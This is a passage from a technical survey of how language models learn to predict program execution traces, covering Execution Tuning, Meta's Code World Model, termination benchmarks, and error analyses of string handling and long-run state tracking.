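| Line-n, search with the true trace | 9 | 9 | 5 |

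Line-1 made 619 correct predictions in a row on the Collatz function for n = 3038. On the counter, the same input requires executing 14,055 lines, and Line-1 predicted every one correctly. Runs this long without an error would be practically impossible at its CRUXEval accuracy of 96.3% per state, so its error rate must have been far lower on these programs than on the benchmark. Average accuracy on one set of programs is therefore a poor estimate of the model's reliability on another.

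The counter's result can be found without working through 14,055 steps. Its four bits return to zero after every 16 increments, so the result depends only on the remainder when `n` is divided by 16. For 3038, the remainder is 14, or 1110 in binary. The direct-answer model evidently hadn't learned this shortcut, since it solved one of nine inputs, about what guessing among 16 possible outputs would give.

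The Fibonacci results are harder to interpret because a model could recall part of the sequence instead of calculating it. The numbers are well known, and the loop that computes them is easy to recognize even under another name.

Length does not explain where Line-1 failed. On both the Collatz function and the counter, it failed for n = 2620 but solved n = 3038, which takes longer. On the counter, the run for 2620 goes through the same bits and loop values as the first 2,620 passes of the run for 3038. Until the loop ends, the states differ only in the value of `n`, which has no effect on the bits at that point. Either this irrelevant number caused the wrong prediction, or the model made its mistake while leaving the loop.

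The dynamic scratchpad did better than the compact one partly because space was limited. The compact scratchpad solved the counter up to n = 103, which takes 479 lines. The next input takes 2,118 lines, which would fit into 8,192 tokens only if each line took fewer than four tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the two would compare if both had enough room.

Evidence from another task suggests that dropping the history may also help by removing earlier errors, which make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigns a number to each of 100 words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. It replaced the models' earlier answers with versions containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate even very large models were at turn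 100. Showing a model only its most recent turns improved its accuracy. Asking ordinary models to reason in writing before each answer did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Only the Qwen3 thinking models, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training by reward), were unaffected.

A dynamic scratchpad removes old mistakes from the model's context, but it also removes the information the model would need to notice them. If Line-1 predicts s = 5 when the true value is 4, the next prompt includes s = 5 as if it were correct.

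### Skipping steps by confidence

Since a dynamic scratchpad holds a complete state, the model can skip lines. The group trained another model, Line-n, to predict the state any number of lines ahead, from 1 to 10. Suppose `f(4)` has just finished the pass with i = 1, so s is 1 and line 3 comes next. After one line i is 2, after two lines s is 4, and after four lines s is 11. To predict the state four lines ahead, the model must work out 2 × (2 × 1 + 2) + 3 without writing down anything in between.

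The next line is much easier to predict, because lines 3 and 4 alternate. It was also easier to predict across CRUXEval. Averaged over jumps of 1 to 10 lines, Line-n predicted the next line correctly 95.1% of the time and the loop counts 96.4%, but the variables only 66.8%.

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues measured the model's confidence by negative log-likelihood (NLL), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to its prediction. A higher NLL means less confidence. As the jumps got longer, accuracy fell gradually and NLL rose. They describe this as calibration, but confidence can fall along with accuracy and still be far too high throughout. The trend is also unsurprising, since longer jumps should be riskier. In practice, it matters more whether NLL can separate right from wrong predictions at a particular point in a particular run.

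The group's next experiment comes close to testing that. From each state, Line-n predicted the outcome of each possible jump, and the system took the jump with the lowest NLL. This was often not the shortest jump. On CRUXEval, the system averaged 2.9 jumps per function, compared with 8.3 single steps for Line-1.

For comparison, another search was allowed to check predictions against the true trace. It treats states as nodes in a graph and correct predictions as edges, then uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest path from the input to the output. This is impractical because it requires running the program first, but it shows how often a chain of correct predictions was available. Instruction-n is the equivalent model for bytecode.

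| Model and choice of jump | CRUXEval-O | Jumps | MBPP subset | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-n, lowest NLL | 60.8 | 2.9 | 43.0 | 15.4 |
| Line-n, search | 70.3 | 1.8 | 59.1 | 7.8 |
| Instruction-n, lowest NLL | 62.5 | 22.4 | 65.6 | 139.8 |
| Instruction-n, search | 73.5 | 4.8 | 88.2 | 35.0 |

In every case, searching over the model's predictions found more correct answers than following its most confident ones, by between 9.5 points (Line-n on CRUXEval) and 22.6 points (Instruction-n on MBPP). Some of that gap may be unavoidable, since the search in effect gets several attempts at each step and is told which is right. Still, on the MBPP subset, Line-n did no better when following its confidence (43.0%) than the direct-answer model (47.3%).

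Results on the long programs varied by program. For Collatz, choosing the prediction with the lowest NLL solved eight of nine inputs, in about 39% as many steps as Line-1. For n = 2620, where Line-1 had failed, 247 choices in a row were good. That can't be luck, so NLL carries information about which predictions are right. The same method solved all five Fibonacci inputs.

On the counter, it solved one of nine inputs. It got n = 4 right and failed at n = 5, a run of only 27 lines that three correct jumps would have covered. The search found a complete route for all nine inputs. For n = 3038, its route took 1,520 jumps, averaging more than nine lines each. The model could therefore predict this program many lines ahead, but within 27 lines it assigned its lowest NLL to a wrong state.

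The study doesn't explain the difference, but the code suggests a possible reason. Each pass through the Collatz or Fibonacci loop executes exactly four lines, while a pass through the counter's loop executes three, five, seven or eight, depending on the bits. To jump ten lines ahead, the model has to determine how many passes fit into them. If it miscounts, it produces a state that the counter does reach slightly earlier or later, which looks as plausible as the right one.

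A low NLL on a long run deserves little trust until someone has tested it on similar programs. The Collatz results were encouraging, but they would not have predicted the results on the counter. Confidence also failed on short runs, so a rule such as "trust it for the first hundred lines" would not have helped. With three programs and 23 inputs, the study can't establish how common either outcome is. It also leaves open whether an absolute limit on NLL, beyond which the system stops and runs the code, would have caught the failures. The experiment used NLL only to rank jumps, and the best-ranked jump may still be bad. Long tasks outside code raise similar doubts about early confidence. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), AI agents searching the web reported a mean confidence of 77% at the halfway point, but only 31% of them succeeded.

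Repeated sampling is another way to gauge confidence. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. Like the dynamic scratchpad, the system shows the model one state at a time. It samples the next move repeatedly until one answer leads all others by a set number of votes. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than one million moves, without an error. The method works as long as the right answer is the most likely one at every step.

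That condition can fail. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle where the goal is to swap two rows of pieces. Most steps were easy, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time, so more votes only reinforced the error. With 13 pieces a side, OpenAI's o4-mini never solved the puzzle by voting alone. It succeeded in 76% of runs when the system also had it predict eight steps ahead from neighboring states and combined the overlapping predictions.

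Line-n would allow a similar check without running the program. One jump of four lines and two jumps of two lines must end in the same state, so if they don't, at least one prediction is wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since both routes can contain the same mistake. Choosing by lowest NLL doesn't use such comparisons.

Other methods skip lines without relying on confidence. Gupta and colleagues built conditions into the CodeTrace programs that do this, and Beck and colleagues' neural debugger lets the user choose the jump with a command.

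### Little effect on writing code

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also tested whether training on traces makes a model better at programming. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a small set of coding examples, either without traces or with traces making up 5% or 10% of the mix. The test problems did not include traces.

The best result came from a training mix with 10% compact scratchpads. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 56.7% to 58.5% on HumanEval (three more of its 164 problems) and from 52.2% to 53.0% on MBPP. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the score rose from 66.3% to 67.5%. With Line-1 traces in the mix, the HumanEval score fell to 53.7%.

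Training on one skill transferred poorly even to closely related skills. Training on direct output prediction raised one CRUXEval-O score from 36.4% to 41.8% but lowered the corresponding CRUXEval-I score from 42.9% to 41.1%, and training on input prediction had the opposite effect.

The group calls the coding results inconclusive, which fits Wang and colleagues' later finding that traces have limited value in fine-tuning. The group suggests that these benchmarks may not depend much on knowing a program's state, and expects traces to help more with work such as writing tests or using a debugger. It also added the traces only in fine-tuning, after the model's general training on text and code, so the experiment can't show what traces would do if used earlier and in much larger amounts.

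## Meta's Code World Model

Meta's research lab FAIR used traces earlier in training, and in far larger amounts, to build CWM, a language model with 32 billion parameters. It released the model in September 2025 under a license that allows only noncommercial research. Several people who had worked on Execution Tuning, including Armengol-Estapé and Carbonneaux, also worked on CWM. Beck and colleagues describe CWM as the first open-weights model (one whose parameters outsiders can download) to learn from Python traces on a large scale during mid-training. Mid-training is a stage between general pre-training and fine-tuning, with its own mix of data.

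### The training data

*CWM* argues that a programmer has to understand what code does when it runs as well as what it looks like, and that developers usually teach models this only in the last stages of training. The team collected five kinds of data to teach it earlier.

| Data | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of single functions | over 120 million functions | Python functions from online sources, with generated inputs |
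| Traces of contest programs | 70,000 traces of 33,000 programs | solutions by Llama 3.1 70B, run on the contests' tests |
| Repository traces | about 70,000 commits (saved versions of a project) | the projects' own tests |
| Traces in prose | 75 million from functions, 110,000 from contest programs | recorded traces that Qwen3-32B rewrote |
| Agent trajectories | 3 million | language models at work on bugs in 3,150 repositories |

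For the single functions, the team generated inputs by fuzzing and by prompting Llama 3 70B. This set has about 120 million functions, some 400 times as many as the roughly 300,000 in Execution Tuning. The model card, Meta's *Code World Model (CWM)*, reports over 200 million traces, which can be consistent with the function count because one function can run on several inputs.

The contest programs include both correct and wrong solutions. The team dropped runs of more than 10,000 line events and traces larger than one megabyte. The longest counter run in Execution Tuning would have exceeded the line-event limit.

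Repositories need more preparation, because a project's code runs only with the right libraries and settings. The team built more than 35,000 containers, which are isolated environments with everything a project needs. To build them, it used an agent that read the installation instructions, and it reused the automated test setups that projects keep on GitHub. It then traced the tests in over 21,000 containers and split the traces into function-sized pieces. When one function called another, the team chose at random whether to keep the inner function's steps. If they were left out, the model had to predict the call's result in a single step.

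The team produced the prose traces by having the open model Qwen3-32B turn recorded traces into step-by-step descriptions, then removed those whose final output differed from the real run's. As with NExT's explanations, this filter checks only the final output, not the steps. Prose can skip repetitive passes through a loop or add a remark about what an operation is for. It is also closer to the text a model writes when it reasons.

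The agent trajectories extend the idea of a program state to a whole computer. An action is now a shell command or a file edit, and the observation is what the computer returns. The agent worked on real GitHub issues in 55% of the trajectories and on bugs the team had introduced, for example by swapping two variables, in the other 45%. The team kept failed attempts because a failed command also shows how the environment responds. CWM learned to predict the computer's responses as well as the agent's actions, but the team skipped half of the responses at random because they varied little.

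Predicting a computer's responses also involves empirical uncertainty. For example, the output of a command that lists a folder's contents depends on files the model may never have seen.

### The trace format

To get a trace of `f(4)`, a user gives CWM the source of `f` and a short `main` function that calls it, with a comment that marks where the trace starts. The model then writes the trace. The part inside `f` looks like this, with plain words and spaces in place of the special tokens that separate the fields:

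```text
event    local variables                     source line
call     {"n": "4"}                          def f(n):
line     {"n": ".."}                         s = 0
line     {"n": "..", "s": "0"}               for i in range(n):
line     {"n": "..", "s": "..", "i": "0"}    s = s*2 + i
line     {"n": "..", "s": "..", "i": ".."}   for i in range(n):
line     {"n": "..", "s": "..", "i": "1"}    s = s*2 + i
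line     {"n": "..", "s": "1", "i": ".."}    for i in range(n):
line     {"n": "..", "s": "..", "i": "2"}    s = s*2 + i
line     {"n": "..", "s": "4", "i": ".."}    for i in range(n):
line     {"n": "..", "s": "..", "i": "3"}    s = s*2 + i
line     {"n": "..", "s": "11", "i": ".."}   for i in range(n):
line     {"n": "..", "s": "..", "i": ".."}   return s
return   "11"                                return s
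```

Each row gives the local variables just before a line runs (the state), followed by the line itself (the action). In the row where the state is s = 4 and i = 3, the action is `s = s*2 + i`, so the next row begins with s = 11. The model writes the source lines as well as the values, so it also has to predict which line runs next, for example that the loop ends after i = 3.

Two dots mark an unchanged value. After the first pass through the loop, s gets two dots because 0 × 2 + 0 is still 0, but the model has to do this calculation to find out that nothing changed. The dots save space, but a row is no longer a complete state. The value of n appears only in the first row, so the model has to look back at it whenever the loop might end. The dynamic scratchpad instead repeats the whole state and drops the history.

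CWM's traces record exceptions, whereas Execution Tuning discarded inputs that caused runtime errors. CWM's traces omit global variables and side effects, so a `print(s)` inside the loop would add rows to the trace without changing any recorded value.

CWM can write a plausible trace for a function whose source code it isn't given, though it wasn't trained directly to do this. The team suspects it learned to do so because some training traces lack the source code of the outside libraries they call. In one example, a program imported an unknown function and contained only a few assertions about its results. CWM wrote a trace consistent with those assertions, in which the function adds two numbers. Other functions could also satisfy them, so the assertions alone don't establish which function was imported.

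### Where the traces enter training

Meta pre-trained the model on 8 trillion tokens, about 30% of them code, then mid-trained it on 5 trillion more. Of the mid-training tokens, 30% came from data made for CWM, mainly the traces and agent trajectories, and 40% came from other code. The other 30% repeated the pre-training mix, because the model's scores on standard tests fell without it. The CWM data comes to about 1.5 trillion tokens, counting repeats, since the team went through each dataset up to four times. This is about 45,000 times the size of the largest repair set that Wang and colleagues used.

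The team then fine-tuned the model on 100 billion tokens, nearly a third of them from the mid-training mix, and finished with reinforcement learning on programming contests, math problems and software repair. In those tasks the model reasoned freely in prose. It earned rewards mainly for correct end results, such as programs that passed their tests, and never for correct execution traces.

### What the traces contributed

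To find out what each kind of data added, the team ran an ablation, which compares versions of a model trained with and without certain data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, then continued training with one trillion tokens of four different data mixes.

Two of the measures use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that a model must resolve by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. They are the share of issues solved and the NLL (lower means more confident) on the correct fixes and on an agent's work on the issues. "Pull requests" are records of code changes developers proposed on GitHub.

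| Mid-training mix | CRUXEval-O | CRUXEval-I | NLL, correct fixes | NLL, agent's work | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 0.64 | 0.39 | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 0.54 | 0.38 | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent trajectories | 74.5% | 54.8% | 0.54 | 0.29 | 22.1% |

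Adding traces raised output prediction by 29 points, and each score has a standard error under two points. Gupta and colleagues gained only 2.3 points with their smaller and more selective set, so either the amount or the form of the traces could explain the difference. Input prediction rose by 5.7 points. This smaller gain is unsurprising because traces run from input to output, while the task is to infer the input from the output.

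The traces had almost no effect on SWE-bench Verified, where the score fell from 18.6% to 18.4%, a difference of one issue out of 500. The two NLL columns barely changed either. The SWE-bench score probably didn't improve because an agent working on a repository can run the code. It has to find the right file and write a good change, but it rarely has to predict what a short function returns.

The agent trajectories raised the share of solved issues to 22.1%, a gain of 18 or 19 issues. Each score has a standard error of nearly two points, so some of that gain could be luck. The NLL on the agent's work fell from 0.38 to 0.29 at the same step, which supports a real effect, though part of that drop may only reflect familiarity with how such trajectories look.

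None of the four mixes included agent trajectories without traces, so the trajectories might have helped just as much on their own. The team also didn't train any of these models with reinforcement learning, so the ablation doesn't test the suggestion in *CWM* that a model that has already learned how an environment behaves should learn faster from rewards.

The finished 32-billion-parameter CWM solved 53.9% of the issues in September 2025. It solved 65.8% when it wrote many candidate fixes and tests, then used the tests to choose among the fixes. The ablation provides no evidence that the Python traces contributed to those scores.

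### Predicting whole traces

The CWM paper compares complete traces written by the finished model with the real ones, using CRUXEval and a held-out part of the function data (scores in percent, September 2025).

| Measure | CRUXEval | Held-out functions |
|---|---|---|
| Final output correct | 88.0 | 94.4 |
| States exactly right | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Source lines exactly right | 96.5 | 98.0 |
| Traces in a valid format | 99.6 | 100.0 |

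If the wrong states occurred independently, only about 71% of the CRUXEval runs would have none, yet 88% had the right output. As with the full scratchpad, the errors must cluster in some runs or leave the output unaffected.

The two dots may inflate the figures for states if the team compared the shortened rows, as the rows' average length of about 12 tokens suggests. Suppose the model writes s = 5 where the real value is 4. In the next row, both traces have two dots for s, so the row counts as correct even though the model's value for s is wrong.

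The functions are also short. Gupta and colleagues built a test called TraceEval from the hardest of their traces, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, reproduced only 5.6% of them exactly. Other new tests use bigger programs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), for example, uses much bigger ones and has models predict either the final output or the main state at two fixed points in the run.

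### Traces against reasoning in prose

The team also compared four ways of predicting an output on CRUXEval-O, before and after reinforcement learning (percent correct).

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| One-step trace, straight to the return value | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| Full trace | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning in prose | 83.3 | 94.3 |

The finished model scores more than six points higher when it reasons in prose than when it writes out the full trace, but it uses 1,164 tokens per answer instead of 497.

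Before reinforcement learning, traces scored four points higher than prose. Reinforcement learning then raised the prose score by 11 points and barely changed the trace score, as would be expected when only answers reached through prose were rewarded. So prose's higher final score doesn't establish that it is the better way to simulate a program. A fair comparison would need a model that was also rewarded for correct traces.

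Prose does have one advantage that more training might not remove. A trace moves one line at a time, however much that line does. One CRUXEval function begins with this line:

```python
i = max(sequence.index(value) - len(sequence) // 3, 0)
```

The sequence is the string "hosu" and the value is "o". When CWM wrote a trace, it had to produce `i` in one step. It wrote 1, which led to the wrong output, "osu". In prose, it worked through the expression in parts. The letter "o" is at position 1, a third of 4 rounds down to 1, and 1 − 1 = 0. With `i` at 0, it reached the correct output, "hosu". Bytecode traces also split a line into steps, but always at the same points, while prose can leave out detail where a line is easy.

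An example in the other direction is a function that changes a list while looping over it:

```python
def f(nums):
    a = 0
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        nums.insert(i, nums[a])
        a += 1
    return nums
```

The input is `[1, 3, -1, 1, -2, 6]`. Each pass copies the element at position `a` and inserts the copy at the same position. Position 0 holds a 1, so the first pass puts another 1 in front of it, and position 1 then also holds a 1. Each of the six passes therefore inserts another 1, so the result begins with seven 1s.

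CWM kept the list correct throughout when it wrote a trace, but made a mistake on the fourth pass when it worked in prose. It read the value at position 3 as 3, though it had just written a list with a 1 there. It then went through the whole run again, made the same mistake, and concluded that the answer seemed correct. A second check by the same model, with the first attempt still in its context, is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

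Such an error can also hide the model's uncertainty, because once it has written a wrong list, it may copy that list into its answer with a probability close to 1.

These scores can't settle how much CWM's prose reasoning owes to traces, because the team trained no 32-billion-parameter version without them. The best hint comes from a comparison with reasoning mode switched off. CWM scored 83.4% on CRUXEval-O and Qwen3-32B 72.5%, although Qwen3-32B was ahead on most of the other tests in the same comparison. The team thinks the tracing data likely explain this exception. (The 83.4% is far above CWM's 66.6% for direct answers, so the prompts in this comparison probably left room for some working.)

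*CWM* proposes combining reasoning in prose with execution traces and includes an early prototype. The prompt contained one worked example in which the model reasoned in prose and then checked its answer with a trace. CWM did the same for a new function that filters a dictionary, and both the reasoning and the trace gave the right result.

### Trace training in 2026

The 2026 reports of similar training, such as the one on CodeTrace, come from research projects. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) replaces CWM's strict format with about 80 million prose descriptions of function runs, partly because the descriptions resemble the reasoning text that models already learn from.

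*StepCodeReasoner* (2026) uses traces during reinforcement learning, a stage where CWM used none. A larger model inserts print statements into a program, and the model being trained has to predict what each will print before giving the final answer. However, CRUXEval scores only the final answer, so a model can succeed with a faulty trace.

Much less is public about commercial models. Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam (2026), in *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, survey code world models and other new approaches to code. They cover only open models and decline to speculate about what closed ones contain.

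### Programs that never stop

Every trace that CWM learned from is finite, but some programs run forever.

```python
def h(s):
    while s != 10:
        s = s*2 + 1
    return s
```

The call `h(10)` returns immediately, while in `h(0)` the variable `s` takes the values 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on without end. A trace of the first thousand passes can't show that `h(0)` never stops, because a program that stops on pass 1,001 could have produced the same trace. Showing this requires reasoning about the code. Since `s*2 + 1` is always odd and 10 is even, the loop can't end unless `s` was 10 at the start.

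A finite trace can show that a program runs forever only if the program's state repeats. In `h(-1)`, each pass computes −2 + 1 = −1, which returns the program to its earlier state, and a deterministic program that does this must repeat forever. But this conclusion holds only if the trace records the complete state, and CWM's traces leave out global variables.

Running a program also cannot confirm that it stops on every input, since there may be infinitely many inputs. The halting theorem shows that no algorithm can decide this for all programs, though many individual programs are easy to judge.

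To test CWM on this problem, the team built HaltEval-prelim, a benchmark of 115 Python programs that stop on every input and 115 that run forever on at least one. They took C programs from two public collections that label each program as terminating or not, translated them into Python with Llama 3 70B, and checked by hand that the labels still held.

A model answers whether the program always stops. If it says no, it must also give an input that makes the program run forever. For `h`, the answer `h(0)` would be correct. The team accepts such an answer if it matches the label and the call is still running after five seconds. A slow call that would eventually stop also passes, so scores can be too high but never too low.

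| Answer (September 2025) | CWM | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Short reasoning, on request | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Full reasoning mode | 0.94 | 0.94 | not available |

CWM's direct answers scored below 0.50, the score of a rule that always answers "stops". The models have a harder task than the rule, though, because they must find an input as well as give a verdict. With full reasoning, CWM and Qwen3-32B both scored 0.94. Qwen3-32B scored higher than CWM in the other two rows, so these results provide no evidence that training on traces helps a model judge termination.

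One of CWM's correct answers involved a recursive function `g`. The model worked out `g(1)` through `g(6)`, got 1 each time, and concluded that `g` returns 1 for every positive input. The conclusion is true, but six cases don't prove it, and CWM only sketched a general argument.

The team had expected termination to be hard and warns against reading too much into the high scores. The benchmark's programs are small and self-contained, while real bugs often occur in large codebases. Real software also has hundreds or thousands of loops that stop for each one that doesn't, while the benchmark is split evenly between the two.

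How far a verdict can be trusted depends heavily on the balance between loops that stop and loops that don't. Suppose a model is right 94% of the time on both kinds, and one loop in a thousand never stops. Among 1,000 loops, it would wrongly flag about 60 as never stopping and most likely catch the one that doesn't, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. A model that had learned from the benchmark to be 94% sure of such flags would be far too confident on real code.

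Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, ran a harder test on 2,328 C programs with a median length of about 6,000 tokens. They used the scoring of an annual competition for program verification tools:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly says that the program always stops | +2 |
| Correctly says that it can run forever, with a valid proof | +1 |
| Correctly says that it can run forever, without a valid proof | 0 |
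| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrongly says that it can run forever | −16 |
| Wrongly says that it always stops | −32 |

Under these rules, a model needs well-calibrated confidence. If it assigns probability p to "always stops", that answer scores 2p − 32(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 16/17, or about 94%. The threshold is the same for "can run forever" if the model has a valid proof. Below that threshold, "unknown" is the better answer.

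Sultan and colleagues sampled each model repeatedly and compared single answers with a rule that gives a verdict only when ten samples agree. The rule raised Qwen3-32B's score from 225 to 2,895, so disagreement between samples is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. Under the rule, CWM scored 3,129 and answered "unknown" for 22% of programs, while GPT-5 scored 3,520 and answered "unknown" for only 3%. CWM's small lead over Qwen3-32B might come from training on traces, but the two models differ in many other ways.

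Every model had trouble with proofs. When CWM correctly concluded that a program could run forever, an independent checker accepted its proof in only 30.6% of cases, compared with 41.4% for GPT-5. The required format, a graph of program states that contains an endless path, was part of the difficulty. On 40 short programs, the group also let models state the condition under which the program never stops, which for `h` would be s ≠ 10. CWM gave a condition equivalent to the correct one on 82% of first attempts, compared with 75% for correct graphs. On the full set, every model's score fell as the programs got longer.

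## Where trace prediction fails: long runs, strings and changed language rules

CWM gets about one CRUXEval output in eight wrong when it writes a full trace. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) looked for what such errors have in common by running the model on the 800 CRUXEval functions and on 723 calls to HumanEval functions, with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer.

| Result (percent) | CRUXEval-O | HumanEval |
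|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.0 | 91.4 |
| Wrong | 14.2 | 4.5 |
| Ran out of tokens | 0.8 | 4.1 |

The right comparison for the 85.0% is the 88% for full traces in *CWM*, not the 94.3% for reasoning in prose. The token limit explains at most 0.8 points of the gap between the two full-trace results. The rest may come from differences in the prompts. Meta started the trace inside the function, with the arguments already listed as the state. Rahmani began with instructions in English, started the trace in a `main` function that calls the function being tested, and asked for the answer in a fixed form at the end.

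### Why strings are hard

On CRUXEval-O, CWM gets about 22% of string outputs wrong, compared with 7% of all others. Strings make up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. They are also overrepresented among the wrong answers on HumanEval, at 17% of outputs and 44% of wrong answers, although only 14 wrong answers there involve strings.

Many of these errors occur in short programs, where the model mishandles a single string method. In one case `rstrip` should have left "XQuery 2." and CWM wrote "XQuery 2.2". Rahmani traces such mistakes to tokens. A tokenizer merges characters that often occur together, so the same characters can end up in different tokens depending on their neighbors. An example is this call, which cuts a string wherever "-." occurs:

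```python
"a-.-.b".rsplit("-.", maxsplit=2)
```

The correct result is `['a', '', 'b']`, with an empty string between the two separators, but CWM output `['a', '-', 'b']`. On its own, "-." is a single token, but the tokenizer splits the longer string into `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.` and `b`, so the token for "-." does not appear in the model's input. The first separator is split between `-` and the first half of `.-`, and the second between the other half of `.-` and `.`.

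Tokenization explains another of Rahmani's examples less well. A program searches " BaB " for " B ", with a space on both sides. The right answer is −1, for no match, but CWM predicted a match at position 1. Here, too, the first token of the search pattern is missing from the text, which should have made "no match" the easy answer. Tokenization can explain why a model has trouble distinguishing individual characters, but it doesn't predict which mistake the model will make.

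Rahmani also rewrote the programs that CWM had failed on, splitting nested expressions into separate steps and replacing some string searches with loops that compare one character at a time. CWM then solved about 43 of its 120 earlier failures, which raised its CRUXEval-O score to 90.4%. This supports the idea that some errors come from values missing from the trace. But Rahmani rewrote only the failures, so the score could only go up, and didn't test the two kinds of change separately. Rewriting also makes traces longer, and it can't help when the model has learned a method's behavior incorrectly.

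### Functions inside functions

A more controlled test nests simple functions, so each works on the previous one's result. For strings, Rahmani tried 25 functions on ten inputs each and kept the 15 that CWM got right at least nine times. CWM averaged 95.3% accuracy on single calls to these 15. Each row for nested calls below is based on 100 random combinations, and the last column shows the expected accuracy if each call independently had a 95.3% chance of being right.

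| Nested string calls | Correct | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

The selection explains some of the gap. A function that CWM gets right only 80% of the time still has a 38% chance of passing a test of ten inputs, so the true average for single calls is probably below 95.3%. But each call also becomes less reliable as the nesting gets deeper. The score of 25% at depth five corresponds to about 76% per call, compared with 87% at depth two.

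One likely reason is that the strings change as the program runs. A sample task starts with "qgjucy", puts a hyphen between the letters, and then twice applies a function that makes characters lower or upper case depending on their position. The hyphens move every letter to an even position (counting from zero), so they all stay lower case and the result is "q-g-j-u-c-y". To predict this, the model has to track positions in a string that is nearly twice as long as the input and that the tokenizer divides differently.

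CWM got ten out of ten right at depth five for each of seven other kinds of data, including lists, sets and dictionaries. Ten samples are weak evidence, because a model that is right 74% of the time will get ten in a row about one time in twenty. The one-sided 95% lower bound on accuracy for each kind is therefore only 74%. Pooling all 70 answers raises the bound to 96%, if the seven kinds are alike enough to count together.

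The comparison is also uneven, because the other functions are very easy, such as `x and True` for truth values or adding a zero to the end of a list, while several of the string functions loop over every character. One of the seven kinds consists of single letters, which Python also treats as strings, and CWM made no mistakes there. This fits the tokenization explanation, because a single letter has no neighbors to merge with, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that long values are harder than short ones. Rahmani suggests models that read bytes or characters instead of tokens, and training one on the same traces would help show which explanation is right.

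### When the trace doesn't fit

On HumanEval, CWM ran out of tokens almost as often as it gave a wrong answer. According to *CWM*, an average row of a CRUXEval trace takes about 12 tokens for the state and 11 for the source line. At that rate, 8,000 tokens hold about 350 rows. The loop function `f` needs 403 rows for `f(200)`, and by the end `s` has 61 digits. Nested loops are worse because the number of rows can grow with the square of the input's length.

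The limit was Rahmani's choice, however. CWM can handle about 131,000 tokens, enough for some 5,700 rows of average length, so a higher limit would probably rescue some of these runs. It would not rescue all of them. One program that ran out of tokens contains this loop:

```python
for n in numbers[index:]:
    numbers.insert(index, n)
```

The program terminates, although Rahmani describes it as an infinite loop over a growing list. Python copies `numbers[index:]` before the first pass, so the insertions don't lengthen the loop, and CRUXEval lists the result as `[-2, 4, -4]`. CWM most likely continued the loop past the point where the program stops. A predicted trace that keeps going is therefore weak evidence that the program itself keeps running.

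### Commands that are not in the program

Long runs can also go wrong well within the token limit. To study this, Rahmani used a test from Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, which they compare to a shell game, where a player has to follow an object while someone shuffles the cups. In the code version, five variables receive values, and each command then rearranges all five:

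```python
a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d    # now 3, 5, 2, 1, 4
a, b, c, d, e = e, b, c, d, a    # now 4, 5, 2, 1, 3
```

Python reads all the values on the right before it assigns any of them. There are no loops, branches or calculations, so the only difficulty is keeping the state correct over 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 commands.

CWM's accuracy fell as the programs grew longer and collapsed beyond 64 commands. The main problem was that CWM has to write the next command as well as the state, and at some point it wrote a command that was not in the program. In a small example with three variables, the program continues with `a, b, c = b, a, c`, but CWM wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b`. It then applied this command, and the error carried into every later state.

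To separate the two tasks, Rahmani used a form of teacher forcing, inserting the correct command at each step so that the model had to predict only the state. Accuracy at 128 commands was then 90%, or about one wrong state in 1,200 if errors are independent.

It is less clear why CWM loses its place, but one possible reason is that its rows have no line numbers. There are only 120 ways to rearrange five values, so a program with 128 such commands must repeat at least one. After a repeated command, the text of the line just executed doesn't determine which line comes next, so the model has to work out its position from earlier steps. The Line-1 model from the Execution Tuning experiments had the next line number in every state and followed one program correctly for 14,055 lines.

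If this is the cause, part of the remedy is simple. In code without branches, a few lines of ordinary software can read the next command from the source and give it to the model. At a branch, the next line depends on the predicted state, but the software could still restrict the model to lines that can legally follow. This would stop the model from generating commands that aren't in the source, though it might still take the wrong branch.

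Rahmani gave GPT-5 the same programs, and its accuracy also fell with length. The two models' results are not directly comparable, because Rahmani prompted GPT-5 to give only the final values, while CWM wrote out every state.

### What shorter traces would cost

Writing the state less often saves tokens, but transformers seem to depend on having it written out. Siems and colleagues fine-tuned a small transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, on programs of 64 commands that printed values after every command, or only after every second, third or fourth. Its accuracy dropped quickly as values were printed less often. When each command rearranged all five variables instead of swapping a few, the model did not learn the task.

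A different type of network did much better. A linear recurrent network keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at each token by multiplying it by a matrix. In the version they used, called DeltaNet, the matrix has the form

A = I − βkkᵀ,

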